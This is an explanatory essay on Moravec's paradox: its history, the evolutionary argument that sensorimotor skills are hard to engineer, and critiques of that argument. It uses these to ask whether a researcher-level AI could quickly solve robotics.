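# Moravec's paradox and whether an AI researcher could quickly solve robotics

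## What Moravec's paradox says and what it is used to argue

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, were easier for computers than tasks people find effortless, such as walking and grasping. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who published it in the 1980s, when a computer could play a respectable game of checkers but a robot needed hours to cross a room. People now cite the paradox when debating whether capable robots would soon follow an AI that could do the work of a good researcher. Designing a robot is research and engineering, so an AI that was good at both could start on it at once. But some people cite Moravec to argue that seeing, walking and handling things are fundamentally harder than research.

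### What Moravec saw

The best-known statement of the paradox is in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes ...". Computers did worse at perception and mobility even though Moravec set a lower standard for those skills. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes the passage at length in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*.

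Moravec had seen this himself with the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot that had a television camera as its only sensor and was steered remotely by a mainframe computer. Its most demanding job, described in *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984), was to reach a point about 20 metres away through a clutter of arbitrary objects. The Cart rolled forward one metre, then stopped for about 15 minutes while the computer worked out from the camera images where the obstacles were and where to go next. A typical trip took twenty of these moves, or five hours, which was as long as the batteries lasted. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) gives the distance as 30 metres in five hours, or ten centimetres a minute.

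Shakey, a robot that the research institute SRI built around 1970, had the same imbalance within a single machine. Its planning program, STRIPS, could work out that to push a block off a platform, the robot should find a ramp, push it against the platform and drive up it. Moravec still thought STRIPS was unmatched in 1984. But Shakey's vision program took about an hour to find a block and a ramp, even in a room with clean walls and a few large, smooth objects. The robot only ever carried out the plan in pieces.

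Robot arms did no better than wheeled robots. Around 1965 researchers began to connect cameras and mechanical arms to computers more powerful than those that had already done well at chess, geometry and calculus problems. With luck, these systems could find a bright block on a dark table and pick it up. Part of the trouble was the amount of data. A good picture reaches the computer as about a million numbers, and nothing in them marks where a teacup ends and the table begins.

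By 1984, computers did arithmetic millions of times faster than people, and programs that reasoned within a narrow speciality ran at roughly human speed, yet the same class of machine took all afternoon to drive a robot across a room. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution, which has had about a billion years to refine the senses and muscles and hardly any time to refine abstract thought.

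### Minsky, Pinker and a dissent from Newell

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, came to much the same view. *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (Minsky, 1986), describes Builder, a program that he and his colleague Seymour Papert developed in the late 1960s to stack children's building blocks using a mechanical hand and a television camera. Builder needed hundreds of small programs. Even the rule that you don't take a block out of the tower in order to add it to the tower needed careful thought. Minsky also remarked that "we're least aware of what our minds do best." If he is right, engineers can learn very little from people's sense of how hard a task is, because the most elaborate processing happens unnoticed.

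Minsky also had his own explanation, which doesn't involve evolution. In *Uncommon Sense*, another section of the same book, he points out that a program solved hard logic problems in 1956 and another solved college calculus problems in 1961, but robots couldn't stack blocks until the 1970s. Neither program contained more than a hundred or so facts, most of them much alike. A child who builds a house of blocks has to know about shape, colour, space, time, support and balance, and has to keep track of what she is doing. Minsky thought the obstacle was the number of different *kinds* of knowledge, each of which has to be stored and used in its own way. This matters for forecasting because, if he was right, a method that could absorb many kinds of knowledge at once ought to remove the obstacle, however long ago the skill evolved.

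The psychologist Steven Pinker summarised the idea in *The Language Instinct* (1994) as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He predicted from it that new machines would threaten the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades. His examples of what a four-year-old does without effort were recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. These tasks are difficult for machines in different ways, so a forecast that groups them together can be right about lifting a pencil and wrong about answering a question.

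Allen Newell, another founder of AI research, had dismissed a similar belief before *Mind Children* came out. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), he wrote that "a myth grew up" that higher reasoning was fairly easy to automate and that the abilities people share with other animals were very hard. He traced the myth to a split between two research communities from 1955 to 1965. One described intelligence with continuous quantities and worked on pattern recognition, such as reading printed characters or identifying spoken words. The other, which became the field of AI, wrote programs that manipulated symbols and worked on games, theorems and puzzles. Each picked the tasks that suited its tools. The recognition tasks looked intellectually shallow to the AI researchers, and Newell wrote that the myth grew up for just that reason.

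This is a weak refutation. Newell spends two sentences on the myth, in a chapter that covers more than thirty controversies, and offers no evidence that the belief was false. He also warns readers that he was a partisan in some of this history, and some of the early problem-solving programs were his own work. But he suspects that the sense of difficulty may have come more from how researchers had divided up the tasks than from the tasks themselves.

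Narayanan turns that suspicion into an objection. He says that testing the paradox would require rating a sample of tasks by how hard they are for people and for machines, then plotting the results, and that nobody has done this. Researchers ignore the countless tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and they mostly avoid tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. With those two groups left out, the remaining tasks will show the paradox whether or not it holds for tasks in general. This seems right as a criticism of any general law that difficulty for people predicts ease for machines. It does less to undermine the narrower contrast that Moravec drew from his own laboratory, because the checkers programs did play well and the Cart did take five hours.

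### From an observation to a forecast

People casually use the name "Moravec's paradox" for three different claims. The first is a historical observation about the programs and robots of a certain period, which later progress in robotics would not make false. The second is an evolutionary argument that skills shaped by natural selection for longer are harder to reproduce by engineering. The third is a forecast that robotics will remain difficult for AI systems that have mastered research. A person can accept the observation and reject the evolutionary argument, as Minsky's rival explanation shows. A person can also accept both and still doubt the forecast, because it involves AI systems that could do the engineering themselves, which did not exist in the 1980s.

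That engineer would be a researcher-level AI, meaning an AI that can do the intellectual work of a skilled scientist or engineer, whether or not it can control a body. It would read the literature, propose designs, write and debug code, plan experiments and interpret the results, but it would not need to be able to fold a towel. Moravec compared how well machines *performed* various tasks, whereas the question here is how well a researcher-level AI could *design* a machine that performs them. It could be good at designing the machine and bad at the tasks themselves, just as aeronautical engineers can design aircraft without having the ability to fly.

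People disagree about whether such an AI is close. Narayanan doubts that success in closed domains like chess carries over to open-ended work like science or law, partly because nothing gives an AI quick, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments as the rules of chess do on millions of games. But someone who doubts that researcher-level AI is close can still have a view on what would happen to robotics if it arrived.

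The forecast also has two versions, which are easy to confuse. The *order claim* is that machines will match human researchers before they match human physical skill. Narayanan's short version is that, if the paradox holds, scientific research will be automated before folding clothes. The stronger *delay claim* is that robotics would remain unsolved for a long time after researcher-level AI exists.

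Suppose, for illustration, that researcher-level AI arrives in 2030 and that robots match human physical skill in either 2032 or 2060. The order claim is true in both cases, but the delay claim is true only if robots take until 2060. An AI that proves theorems but can't load a dishwasher is decent evidence that research will fall first. It doesn't help us choose between 2032 and 2060, because both futures include a period with such AIs. To support the delay claim, the evidence has to be about the length of the gap, which depends on what robotics still lacks and how quickly a very able researcher with many copies of itself could supply it.

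Moravec's own predictions are closer to the case for robots following quickly than to the delay claim. In *Robots That Rove* he expected artificial minds to reason far better than people but perceive and move only about as well, which fits the spirit of the order claim. But he also expected people to put multitudes of cheap machines to work as programmers and engineers, improving the hardware and software of their own successors, and he thought this would make progress even faster.

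Both claims need a standard for when a machine has matched human physical skill, and the choice of standard can move the date by years. In his 2000 essay, Moravec recalled that customers for industrial mobile robots routinely sent back machines that worked faultlessly for a month and then wedged themselves into a corner, rolled over an employee's foot or fell down the stairs, but accepted robots that went six months between mistakes. He also noticed that commercial mobile robots tended to use techniques about a decade after they first worked in a laboratory. If a lag of that size persisted, someone who dates success by the first good demonstration and someone who dates it by the first dependable product could disagree by about ten years on the length of the delay.

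### What a robot's designer has to supply

Physical skill here mostly means sensorimotor skill, the ability to sense the surroundings and move accordingly in real time. Robots have the most trouble with the part of it called dexterity, the skilled handling of varied objects with hands or grippers, including objects that are soft, slippery or partly hidden. A person or an AI building a machine with such skills has to supply a body, a policy, and the data or trials to train the policy.

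The body is the hardware, meaning the motors, joints, grippers, sensors and battery. In 2000, Moravec thought engineers could already build bodies good enough for manual work and that the missing part was the mind. An earlier example was Pluto, a robot his group at Carnegie Mellon built in the early 1980s. It had three wheel assemblies that it could steer and drive independently, so in principle it could travel in any direction while spinning. But nobody could work out how to coordinate them, and in 1984 Moravec reported that Pluto was nearly immobile.

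Pluto lacked an adequate policy, the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. In Moravec's day programmers wrote policies by hand, with separate routines for tasks such as following a wall or backing away from a staircase. Today the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which engineers train to produce the behaviour they want by adjusting those numbers. When the network takes in camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements, roboticists call it a vision-language-action model.

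The two main ways to train a policy are reinforcement learning and imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. A designer might give a walking robot points for each metre it covers and deduct points when it falls, and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour earned more points. The designer can score walking without knowing how to walk, though a careless score can reward silly behaviour. In imitation learning, the policy trains on recorded demonstrations. Each recording pairs what the robot sensed at a given moment with the demonstrator's next movement, and the policy learns to produce the same movement in similar circumstances.

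The demonstrations often come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, for instance by moving a matching pair of arms whose motions the robot copies. Companies can also use teleoperation just to get a job done, so a video of a robot tidying a kitchen shows little about its policy unless the viewer knows whether a person was controlling it.

Trial and error on real hardware is slow and expensive, because robots can't practise faster than real time and they break. Simulation-to-reality transfer avoids much of this time and expense. Engineers train the policy in a physics simulator, where thousands of virtual robots can practise at once without damage, and then run it on a real robot. How well this works depends on how accurately the simulator models the relevant physics. For example, a policy that has learned to exploit an error in the simulated friction will fail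 on a real floor.

None of these ideas is especially new. In 2000, Moravec sketched versions of several of them. He described robots that would receive positive signals for finishing a job fast or keeping their batteries charged and negative ones for breaking or hitting something, and later robots that would learn by imitation and rehearse tasks in simulators tuned to match reality. The ideas make different demands on a researcher. A reward function or a simulator is software, so a researcher-level AI could write one as fast as it can think and compute, but recording a teleoperated demonstration of shirt folding requires a robot, a person and a shirt, and takes as long as the folding does.

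## The case that evolved skills stay hard to engineer

The evolutionary argument begins with how long natural selection has worked on different human abilities and ends with a forecast about robots. At its strongest, it goes like this:

1. Natural selection worked on sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but on abstract thought for perhaps 100,000.
2. The longer selection works on a skill, and the more survival and reproduction depend on it, the better the resulting design and the harder it is for engineers to match.
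3. A researcher-level AI would be strong in the new skill, abstract thought, but would inherit nothing of the old ones.
4. So robotics would stay hard for a researcher-level AI.

Moravec supplied the timescales and the idea that long selection leaves a skill well organised in the brain. In 2024, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, added the condition about survival and reproduction. The steps about a researcher-level AI come from the more recent debate over whether such an AI would quickly solve robotics.

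### Moravec's explanation and Brooks's timeline

Moravec used evolution to guide robot design before he used it to explain why engineers failed. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980), he noted that almost all intelligent animals are large and mobile, while plants and animals fixed in place lack imaging eyes and complex nervous systems. A moving animal meets so many different situations that general abilities serve it better than specialised ones. He took this as a reason to build mobile robots.

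By the time of *Mind Children*, Moravec was using the same evolutionary history to explain why roaming robots performed so badly. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) quotes the passage. Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of the world and how to survive in it. He described reasoning as a thin layer on top that works only because this older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. "We are all prodigious Olympians in perceptual and motor areas," he wrote, so good that we make hard things look easy. He thought that abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seemed difficult only because people hadn't mastered it yet.

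In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec added that people overlook their skill at seeing and moving because every human and most animals have it. He also shortened the period from a billion years to hundreds of millions, which better fits his earlier accounts of the fossil record. In 1984 he described the most complicated animals of a billion years ago as something like hydras, with a primitive net of nerves and no eyes or brain. His 1980 account dates the first imaging eyes in our line to about 450 million years ago.

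Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, gave the argument its best-known timeline in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990). Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and photosynthetic plants a billion years later. Fish and other vertebrates arrived around 550 million years ago, mammals 250 million, and the immediate predecessors of the great apes 18 million. Brooks dated humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago, agriculture to 19,000, writing to under 5,000, and expert knowledge to the last few hundred. He concluded that moving around in a changing world and sensing it well enough to survive must be the harder part of intelligence, because developing those abilities took up most of evolutionary history.

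Some of these dates have since been revised. Zador puts the first vertebrates at about 500 million years ago and modern humans at only a few hundred thousand, and Moravec dates agriculture to less than 10,000 years ago. If anything, the corrections sharpen the contrast. But only roughly the last 500 million years of Brooks's timeline are relevant to walking and grasping, since life in the first three billion years was mostly single cells and plants.

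A bigger difficulty is that Brooks's claim about reasoning is conditional. He wrote that problem solving, language and reason are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". Zador similarly claims that if engineers ever reach the intelligence of a mouse, human intelligence may be only a small step further, provided the neural foundation is solid. Both statements imply that machines should get good at perceiving and moving before they get good at reasoning, which is the reverse of the order claim. If reasoning can't work without a sensorimotor foundation, then nobody will build the kind of AI the argument depends on, one that can reason like a researcher but is very bad at physical tasks.

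Chatbots write fluent English without ever having had a body, which is evidence against Brooks's view that reasoning must rest on one. Someone defending the order claim can keep Brooks's dates but has to drop that view. Moravec was already closer to this position in 1991, when he expected the conventional AI industry to keep perfecting reasoning while roboticists built up perception and movement separately, until somebody joined the two.

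### Could symbols let engineers skip the early stages?

Brooks raised an objection to his own timeline. Evolution moved quickly once it had produced symbols and representations, so perhaps symbols were the key invention, and AI researchers could avoid the long early struggle by starting with them.

Brooks answered that people had tried this, and that mobile robots built around symbols had performed worse than robots built from direct links between sensing and action. A planning program might reason well about boxes and doorways, but somebody still has to connect the word "doorway" to sensor readings. Brooks called this connection physical grounding, and he thought that without careful work on it, the symbols would never match what the robot's sensors and motors did.

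He supported his argument with working robots. His group built their control programs in layers, each of which linked sensing to action by itself. One robot, Allen, had a bottom layer that steered it away from anything its sonar detected, a second that made it wander, and a third that sent it towards distant places. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars, could avoid obstacles, wander and chase moving objects using a control program that fitted entirely on a chip with 256 logic gates.

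In 1990, this was a good reply to people who wanted to control robots with symbols. It applies less to a researcher-level AI, which could use symbols to design the robot and leave them out of the control program. An engineer who writes a simulator and a reward function for a walking robot reasons in words and equations. But the resulting policy works directly on joint angles and sensor readings, so training would provide the grounding Brooks wanted.

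The toy cars are also weak evidence against the premise that old skills are the hard ones. Avoiding obstacles is among the oldest animal behaviours, and Brooks reproduced a crude version of it with 256 gates. He could fairly reply that a toy car that avoids walls is still far from a squirrel. But the squirrel can't be hard to match just because avoiding obstacles is an old skill.

### Erdil's two conditions

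*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) starts with another case where a skill's evolutionary age wrongly predicts how hard it is to engineer. Basic communication is old, yet computers send each other information far faster than people can. Erdil thinks Moravec's explanation captures something important but is inadequate as it stands. He proposes that we should expect the brain to be exceptionally good at a skill only if the skill meets two conditions.

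One condition is that the skill must be old, because natural selection is slow. Even a trait as valuable as antibiotic resistance is to bacteria in a laboratory can take hundreds of generations to spread to most of a population. The other condition is that performing the skill better must greatly increase the number of descendants an animal leaves. Otherwise, the skill could exist for a very long time without selection improving it much.

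Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but abstract reasoning is too new to. Communication is old, but Erdil argues that selection on it was weak until human culture began to grow quickly, because being good at communicating doesn't help much when the rest of your species is bad at it.

The repair is sensible, but the example is strange. Erdil compares communication by bandwidth, the amount of data sent per second, and a cable does well on that measure without understanding anything. If communicating means working out what someone is trying to tell you, computers were poor at it for decades. So the exception depends partly on how one defines the skill, and a defender of the theory could explain away other awkward cases by redefining the skills involved.

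Erdil acknowledges that his argument also assumes there was still room for improvement. Evolution might have found the best design early, in which case more time would not have helped. He takes the poor performance of current AI systems on some tasks as evidence, though not decisive evidence, that further optimisation does lead to much better designs. But the theory is meant to explain that same poor performance, so the argument risks being circular without an independent measure of how much selection improved a skill.

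### From computing power to learning algorithms

Moravec did have an independent measure, the computing power needed to match what the brain does. He compared the retina with robot vision programs that also detect edges and motion, and estimated in 1991 that matching one retina would take a billion computations a second, the power of a leading supercomputer. Arithmetic was at the other extreme. William Shanks spent several years in the nineteenth century working out 707 digits of pi by hand, and everything after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion. Moravec concluded that the average computer was a million times more capable than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

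On this view, old skills are hard because they need a lot of computing, and computing keeps getting cheaper. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power at about 100 trillion instructions a second. The specialised chips in Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, were equivalent to about a thirtieth of that. A thirtyfold increase takes about five doublings, and Moravec believed that the computing power available to AI programs was then doubling every year. A robot couldn't have used Deep Blue's chess chips, so the real gap was wider, but these figures don't suggest that robots would lag for generations.

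The computing power has since arrived. Erdil estimates the brain's speed as follows:

- The brain has about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses, the connections between nerve cells.
- Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average, and each firing does about as much work as one simple arithmetic step in an artificial neural network.
- That gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second.
- A person lives for about a billion (10⁹) seconds before the age of 30, so the total for learning to be an adult is 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations.

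The speed is similar to that of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. As for the total, *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) says that the training of leading AI systems passed 10²⁴ operations about two years earlier. If robots lacked only computing power, they should by now be about as capable as people.

Erdil attributes differences in performance to computing power, data and algorithms. He thinks current AI systems have at least as much computing power as a human brain and much more data. If their algorithms were equally good, they would be superhuman at every task. They aren't, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks. He expects the brain's advantage to be largest in the skills that evolution optimised most, where it also has the help of well-designed organs such as eyes and ears.

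This argument's weak point is data. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read, but no comparable archive records what people's hands feel and do when they tie a shoelace. Erdil says only that AI developers can match a human lifetime of data "on most tasks". If manipulation is an exception, robots could be bad at it because they lack experience, and their failures wouldn't show that the brain has a better algorithm.

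### What fits in a genome

Erdil says the advantage lies in *learning* algorithms because of what he calls the genome information bottleneck. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections took one byte to record, recording them all would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and Erdil gives its size as 400 megabytes. So the genome can't list the connections. It can only specify general features such as the brain's architecture, how it learns and some basic instincts, and the connections have to come from development and experience.

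His figure of 400 megabytes for the genome looks too low. Each base pair is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to record, so three billion base pairs take 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Using one bit per base pair would give 375 megabytes, which may be where the 400 comes from. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) uses two bits per base pair to calculate the size of a small worm's genome. Even at 750 megabytes, the human genome is too small to store a wiring diagram of the brain, which holds about 130,000 times as much information, down from 250,000 times with the 400-megabyte figure. Erdil also mentions that a person's genome compresses to 4 megabytes, but only because people's genomes are nearly identical. The shared part also helps build the brain, so the larger figure is the relevant one.

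Moravec himself pointed out in 1998 that an insect's genome is large enough to specify the connections of its hundred thousand neurons, whereas people have 100 billion neurons and only a few billion bits of genome. So we can't take literally his earlier statement that the brain holds a billion years of experience. Anything we inherited from those years had to fit in less than a gigabyte, along with the instructions for building the rest of the body.

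But a good general method of learning wouldn't by itself explain why people are so much better at catching a ball than at algebra, since they learn both with the same brain. To explain the difference, Erdil needs the genome to contain something specific to seeing and moving, and he does say that the brain runs several algorithms, some of them no better than those in AI systems. The genome calculation alone doesn't show how much of what we inherit is specialised.

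Zador starts from the same calculation and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and much less from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months, and spiders are born ready to hunt. These animals haven't had time to learn these skills from scratch. Zador thinks the genome holds compressed rules for wiring a brain that already works fairly well or can learn very fast.

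Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether that much compression is possible. They trained an artificial network with about 600,000 adjustable numbers to recognise handwritten digits, along with a second network of about 2,000 numbers that generated the first network's connections. The generated network got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. With the connections compressed about a thousandfold, it got 79% right. On a harder set of colour photographs, a 92-fold compression gave 76%, compared with 89% after full training.

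So a short set of rules can produce a network that works from the start. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) also found that small generating networks could produce solutions that performed as well as directly trained ones and were far more compressed. But Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, would need to be compressed by a factor of 100,000 to a million, far beyond what they achieved, and recognising digits is a different task from walking. The compressed networks in the photograph test also learned no faster afterwards, although they started from a better place.

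If Erdil is right, engineers mainly need better learning algorithms. If Zador is right, they also need the starting structure that lets a colt stand up on its first day. That would be a better reason to think evolution gave animals something hard to replace. In both cases, the inherited part is small enough to fit on a memory stick, so a robot's designers don't have to reproduce hundreds of millions of years of detail. It may still be hard to find, because even a short program can take a very long search.

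### Are people alike at walking because they all practise?

Erdil also proposes a way to tell, without looking at robots, which skills evolution optimised most. Strong selection for a trait should leave people with little variation in it. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but he thinks one person could easily be ten times as productive as another at mathematical research for genetic reasons. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed the typical one, so they think chess is hard and moving their muscles is easy. Erdil suggests that the tasks that seem hard by this measure, where people differ most, are the ones AI will do first.

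Another possible explanation is that people are similarly good at walking because they all do it every day. Erdil anticipates this and says the comparison should hold training time fixed. That is the right condition, but it's hard to apply because almost everyone has walked for thousands of hours by adulthood, and very few people have spent that long on mathematics. He offers no data from people with equal practice at both.

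Reading suggests that similar ability across people is not a reliable sign of long optimisation by evolution. Writing is about 5,000 years old, so selection can't have done much to improve reading specifically, yet most literate adults read a street sign equally well. A skill that evolution had long optimised should have been hard to automate, but Moravec reports that programs could read most printed and typewritten text by the end of the 1980s. Nearly everyone in a literate society practises reading, and practice seems able to make people alike without much help from evolution.

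How similar people seem at a skill also depends on how we measure it. Walking across a room is a pass-or-fail test that almost everyone passes, whereas research has no maximum score. If we measured walking by how well people cross a tightrope, they would differ enormously.

Variation in skill is an unreliable guide to the jobs that matter most in the robotics debate. Surgery is a recent human invention, and surgeons with similar training differ in skill, so by this measure it should be fairly easy to automate. But Erdil expects it to be hard because it demands dexterity. The two parts of his theory conflict here, and he gives more weight to the demand for perception and movement. He acknowledges that variation doesn't always work well and is only one signal among many. It hardly helps with a task like folding clothes, which is new but uses old abilities of hand and eye.

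The colt is better evidence for Erdil's side. It walks before it has had a chance to practise, so its ability to walk must come mostly from evolution. Human babies take about a year to walk, so either evolution or practice could explain how they do it.

### The jobs Erdil expected to go first

Erdil combined the evolutionary argument with one about data. He expected AI to take over a task sooner if evolution had done little to optimise it and if AI could train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. The tasks he expected AI to take over early were the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, software engineering, and art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images. He also included large parts of senior management, though he expected AI to make managers more productive rather than replace them. He expected car mechanics, plumbers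 and surgeons to hold out longer. He didn't put teachers and pharmacists in that group because, although they work in person, they don't need complex physical skills.

He published this in December 2024, and by October 2026 the broad order had held up. AI systems had taken on much of the routine work of programming and become far better at mathematics, while humans still did most plumbing, car repair and surgery. Driving fits this order less well, because it relies heavily on perception and yet self-driving cars are already on public roads. Narayanan points this out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, where he also calls the evolutionary explanation "highly dubious".

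The successes are weak evidence about evolution, though, because someone who had never heard of Moravec could have predicted most of them from the data available on the internet. There are huge public collections of code, novels and pictures, and nothing like that for plumbing.

Research would be a better test of the two explanations, because evolution did little to optimise our ability to do it but good training data is scarce. Erdil recognised the shortage and expected that paying people to generate data, along with using AI-generated data, could probably get around it. If AI becomes an excellent researcher despite having few good examples to learn from, that will support his view that recent skills are easier to engineer. Progress in mathematics supports it only partly, because a computer can check many of the answers.

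### An order or a delay

Taken at face value, the argument gives some support to the order claim that machines might match researchers before they match plumbers, even if a shortage of data explains much of the same pattern. The delay claim depends on a long gap between those two achievements, which neither Moravec nor Erdil predicted.

Moravec described human abilities in 1998 as a landscape that rising water is slowly flooding. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and the peaks included locomotion and hand-eye coordination. The image describes the order in which machines would match human abilities, but he expected even the peaks to be under water within another half century. In 1991 he had predicted that robots would gain human-like reasoning in the 2030s, after they had mastered movement and perception. *Mind Children*, the source of the evolutionary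 explanation, predicted machines equal to humans within forty years.

Erdil argues that some tasks will be automated earlier than others, and his 2025 essay also estimates when AI might match the brain as a whole. AI developers had by then used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total, and he takes 10⁴⁵ as an upper limit on what evolution could have used to find the brain's algorithms. He assumes that the amount engineers need to match the brain is equally likely to fall at any power of ten in between. If total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a 16 to 20% chance of matching the brain by then. Erdil rounds this to 20%, then halves it to 10% to allow for errors in the model.

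The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal likelihood, for which Erdil has no particular evidence. But the calculation covers everything the brain does, including grasping and walking, and sets no later date for them. He also thinks the true chance should be higher than 10%, because engineers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on computing. If so, they could match an old skill without finding evolution's solution to it.

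Roboticists' experience gives the delay claim better support. In 1991 Moravec complained that researchers from other parts of computer science kept arriving with a favourite method, producing a few simple demonstrations and then getting stuck on real problems. A researcher-level AI might follow the same pattern. But his list of overpromoted methods included neural networks, which eventually became useful even though the evolutionary age of the skills they were meant to reproduce had not changed.

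Estimating the delay from evolutionary time would require knowing how much engineering work corresponds to a million years of selection. Nobody has a figure for that, and there's no reason to expect it to be the same for every skill. Selection acts over generations, and animals don't inherit what their parents learned. As Moravec pointed out in 1998, engineers can copy what one robot has learned into all the others. So the 450 million years since the first imaging eyes are no guide to how long robots would lag behind researcher-level AI.

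## The case that evolutionary age is a poor guide to difficulty

The evolutionary argument requires only that older skills are generally harder to build than newer ones, not a conversion rate between years of selection and years of engineering. But there are reasons to doubt even this weaker claim. The pattern may come from which tasks people choose to discuss. Reasoning could also have appeared late because it was harder to evolve. Natural selection searches so slowly that its timescales may be of little use to engineers. And Moravec, who proposed the explanation, expected faster computers to close the gap within decades.

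### Which tasks people discuss

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, by Narayanan, argues that researchers mostly ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines and tasks that are hard for both. He says AI researchers are interested in tasks like playing soccer, which are easy for people and hard for machines, because human players prove that the skill is possible. He also says companies spend heavily on making machines even better at tasks like searching the web because these are hard for people and easy for machines.

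The two neglected groups are large but uninteresting. The hard group includes picking hit songs, building a Dyson sphere (a hypothetical structure around a star to collect its energy) and solving thousands of NP-complete problems. Computer scientists have strong mathematical reasons to think that no program will ever solve large cases of NP-complete problems exactly in a reasonable time, so they mostly work on approximate versions.

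Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four groups. People find 200 of them easy, and machines can do half of those and half of the rest, so knowing that a task is easy for people doesn't help predict whether machines can do it. If we ignore the tasks that are easy for both and the tasks that are hard for both, machines fail at every remaining task that people find easy and succeed at every one that people find hard. The paradox then looks like a perfect law, but only because we left out the tasks that contradict it.

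People's memories could have the same effect even if researchers had no preferences. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the "availability heuristic". They have little reason to remember that children and computers can both add single digits, or that geopolitical forecasting is hard for both. A computer beating a grandmaster while a robot fumbles the chess pieces is more memorable. If people mostly remember the surprising cases, they'll think that tasks that are easy for humans are hard for machines and vice versa, when the two kinds of difficulty may be mostly unrelated.

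Neither objection undermines the narrower claim that robots handle objects worse than people do, because anyone can check it task by task without deciding which other tasks belong in the sample. The objections are a bigger problem for the evolutionary explanation. If people picked the examples because they were surprising, the theory's fit with those examples is only weak evidence for it.

A fairer test would compare the age of many skills with how hard engineers found them. Machines had copied an old skill with simple hardware before Brooks's toy cars did. Around 1950, the brain researcher William Grey Walter built eight small robots called tortoises, each with one light sensor and two vacuum-tube amplifiers. They moved around a lighted hutch until their batteries ran low, then went inside to recharge. In 2000, Moravec compared this behavior to the way bacteria, which are among the oldest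 forms of life, react to their surroundings. Picking hit songs, by contrast, is a very recent human activity, and machines are still bad at it.

Moravec's list of notable robots runs in evolutionary order. He likened the tortoises to bacteria, a 1960s robot that plugged itself into wall outlets to a paramecium, the Stanford Cart to a slug and his own robots of 2000 to a guppy. So roboticists reached the oldest behaviours first. Defenders of the evolutionary argument can reply that difficulty depends on how much evolution has refined a skill since it appeared, and that a human eye is far more elaborate than the first eye. This is a good reply, but it makes complexity the obstacle. Age is then only a rough clue to complexity, since the behaviour of bacteria is very old but simple.

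### Abilities that evolved more than once

When Moravec argued in 1980 that roboticists should build mobile machines, he pointed out that good eyes and relatively intelligent behaviour had evolved several times in animals that move around. Examples include the line from fish to mammals and birds, which also descend from reptiles but developed separately from mammals. Moravec reported that crows can recognise quantities of up to seven at a glance, while people manage three or four without counting. He also described experiments that occasionally switched which response earned an animal a reward. Most animals found this confusing, but birds and primates caught on after the first switch.

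Moravec's most surprising case was the octopus, whose closest relatives include slow, nearly blind shellfish. Its eyes are fixed to the surrounding skin and its brain forms a ring around its gullet, so its intelligence clearly evolved separately. He described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster sealed in a fishbowl with a large cork. The octopus probes the bowl for a while, then wraps several arms around the glass and one around the cork, pulls the cork out and eats the lobster.

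*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) adds to the list elephants and a crow named Betty, who bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. It estimates that the last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Complex learning, memory and tool use then evolved both in our line and outside it.

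Human-style reasoning may have come late because it was less likely to evolve. As far as anyone knows, it evolved only once, whereas eyes and clever animals evolved repeatedly, which suggests that natural selection produces them fairly easily. Brooks took the hundreds of millions of years before reasoning appeared as a sign that perception and movement were the hard part. Someone could accept his timeline and draw the opposite conclusion, because a long wait for an unlikely event doesn't show that what came before it was difficult.

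This reading also has problems, including a selection effect that is the main subject of Shulman and Bostrom's paper. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, everyone who asks how likely this is lives on a planet where it happened. We know that our ancestors became intelligent, but we can't infer from that fact alone how likely it was.

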